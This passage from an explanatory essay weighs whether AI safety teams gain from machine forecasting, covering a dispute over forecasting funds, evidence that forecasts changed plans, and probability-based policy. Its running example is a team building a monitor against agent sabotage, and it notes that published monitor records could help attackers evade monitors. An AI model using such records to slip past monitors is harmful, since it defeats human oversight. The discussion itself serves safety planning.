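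The essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part takes. If the monitoring team spends 10% of its time choosing projects, choosing instantly would make the team only 11% faster. But a forecast can also improve the choice, which affects the value of the other 90% of the team's time, and Amdahl's law doesn't limit that gain. In the earlier example, even a modestly accurate forecaster more than doubled the team's chance of picking the best of eight monitor ideas.

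The essay is more convincing when it argues that someone has to generate the solutions. A team that picks the best of eight poor monitors still has a poor monitor. If safety research is limited mainly by the quality of its ideas, which also limited Foster and colleagues' agent, an extra month spent inventing a ninth idea could be worth more than one spent ranking the first eight. The author also expects research on forecasts to reach diminishing returns sooner than research on solutions, but admits having no model to support this.

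In 2026 a similar argument broke out over money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was written by someone who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year. The post is aimed at effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good. It estimates, without a full tally, that they have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and that the work has taken up thousands of person-years. Other causes can show results, such as lives saved from malaria or hens no longer in cages, but the author could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. The author thinks supporters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on.

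The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who disclosed that interest, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and had advised senior US national security officials, but that confidentiality prevented it from publishing most of the details. The chief executive thought it fairer to compare the institute with research organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also hard to measure. The chief executive also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointing at forecasting AI capabilities, and that it was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

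The critic answered that people who work in forecasting should assume they overrate it. Another reader observed that little of the institute's defence remained without the parts about AI, so its work should be judged against other AI safety spending, which is a demanding standard. The chief executive agreed that this was broadly the right comparison.

On the public evidence, the critic has the stronger argument about past spending. Funders who have seen the confidential cases may reasonably disagree, but nobody else can check those cases. But the dispute was mostly about platforms, tournaments and panels of people, which are expensive. The chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. A safety team that pays $1.40 for an answer needs much less evidence of impact than a donor who gives millions to a platform. A team that plans to spend an engineer-year building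 a forecaster needs an amount of evidence closer to what the donor needs.

### Evidence that forecasts have changed plans

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a safety team changed its research plan because of a machine forecast. The closest documented example involves human forecasters and a funder. Participants in the 2022 existential-risk tournament predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would be saturated within a few years. The tournament also showed that people's disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later invited proposals for better benchmarks.

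The institute's chief executive says people told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the funder's decision, and the funder's public call cites the tournament. The forecasts were one influence among several, and nobody knows whether the funder would have acted without them. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to take longer than it did to reach high scores on several benchmarks, but that mistake did no harm here, because faster saturation made new benchmarks more necessary.

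Other evidence is weaker. One participant in the funding dispute claims that prediction markets in two shared offices affected which projects people chose. The institute's chief executive says that forecasts of AI timelines influence many people's careers, which is plausible but doesn't show that the forecasts improved their choices. An influential forecast can also make a plan worse. One reader objected that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far too low, so the institute's advice might have weakened AI companies' safety policies.

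Some forecasting projects aren't designed to change particular plans. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of the yearly AI forecasting surveys says they are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations, and who predicts it well. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and guessed that others spent between 20 and 60 hours in total. Running it was a borderline decision even though it took so little time.

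The lack of published cases isn't strong evidence that forecasts never help, because safety teams seldom publish the plans they abandoned and machine forecasters have only recently come close to matching professional forecasters. A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one. The researcher expected most organisations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them.

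A safety team could check with little effort whether forecasts change its plans. Before opening each forecast, it would write down what it intends to do, and afterwards it would record whether the plan changed. If none of 20 plans changed, the true share of plans that change would probably be below 14%. The team could then ask fewer forecasting questions, or choose ones closer to its thresholds.

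### Whether companies will build good forecasters anyway

Commercial developers have strong financial reasons to improve forecasting. FutureSearch sells forecasts, Bridgewater invests money, and a developer whose system beats a prediction market can profit by trading on it. In an earlier round of the funding dispute, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money, since, in their view, paying customers are a sign of value.

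A safety team could also improve its forecasts by waiting and switching to a newer model. At the rate Metaculus estimated, leading models would gain about 5.4 points in its bot tournaments over the six months that two engineers might spend on a forecasting system. That is about as much as the least successful of the top five bots gained from its scaffold. A scaffold might add to the newer model's gain if it worked with that model, but a better model sometimes makes parts of a scaffold unnecessary, as Murphy's results on recalibration suggest.

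The main reply is that companies build what customers will pay for. They can make much more money predicting prices, sport and elections than predicting whether a monitor will catch sabotage. Even FutureSearch's automatically generated question set had no AI category. An AI company also has little reason to investigate whether its model gives favourable forecasts about the company's own products.

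If the project is a general forecaster, the case against spending effort on it is stronger than the case for it. A small safety team is unlikely to beat companies at this for long, and it can buy their forecasts for very little. Filling the gaps that companies leave would cost less. Safety researchers could write and resolve forecasting questions about safety benchmarks, record their own experiments (including the failures), and test whether swapping the developers' names changes the forecasts.

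This work would stay useful when the team changed models. Some of it could still help capabilities research, because Wang and colleagues found that records from one pre-training setting improved predictions in others. Records of which monitors caught which kinds of sabotage seem less likely to help anyone train a stronger model, though releasing the wrong ones could help an attacker avoid the monitors.

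### Probabilities without reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't impose burdensome policies because of a forecaster's probability estimate. It has to justify its decisions to the people who bear the burden, and a bare probability gives them no reasoning to examine. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which would require people and companies to give up a present benefit because of a speculative future risk.

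Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can point to similar past events, as car insurers do, or use a reliable theory, as scientists partly do when they estimate the risk from asteroids. A forecaster can also rely on judgment and a good record. For human extinction caused by AI, they find no similar events and no adequate theory, and a record of predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of this risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The high end of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

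A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, and prefer policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates. The case against using extinction probabilities to justify costly laws is well supported, but it doesn't establish that the risk is low. Someone who wants policies to work across a range of estimates should include high estimates in that range.

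Little of this applies to a team deciding how to use its own engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they favour forecasting milestones such as benchmark results, where a forecaster can build a relevant record. They also warn about how forecasting questions define their terms. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant very little for policy.

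The monitoring team can build its monitor because a well-tested system gave a 35% chance that it will be needed. If the forecast is wrong, the team has wasted its own time. But if the team asks the company to delay a product or stop using the agents until the monitor is ready, other departments and customers would bear the consequences, and they could reasonably ask for more than a probability. A team that publicly cites the forecast to support a new law would need to meet the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor set for governments.

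Reasons are useful in private too, because they help a team find mistakes it couldn't see from a probability alone. For example, a system that overlooked the panel of researchers in the METR question would give far too low a forecast. Anyone who knew the rules could spot the error if the written explanation never mentioned the panel. But a language model can write a plausible explanation for a bad forecast, so the team should check that the sources it cites support its most important claims.
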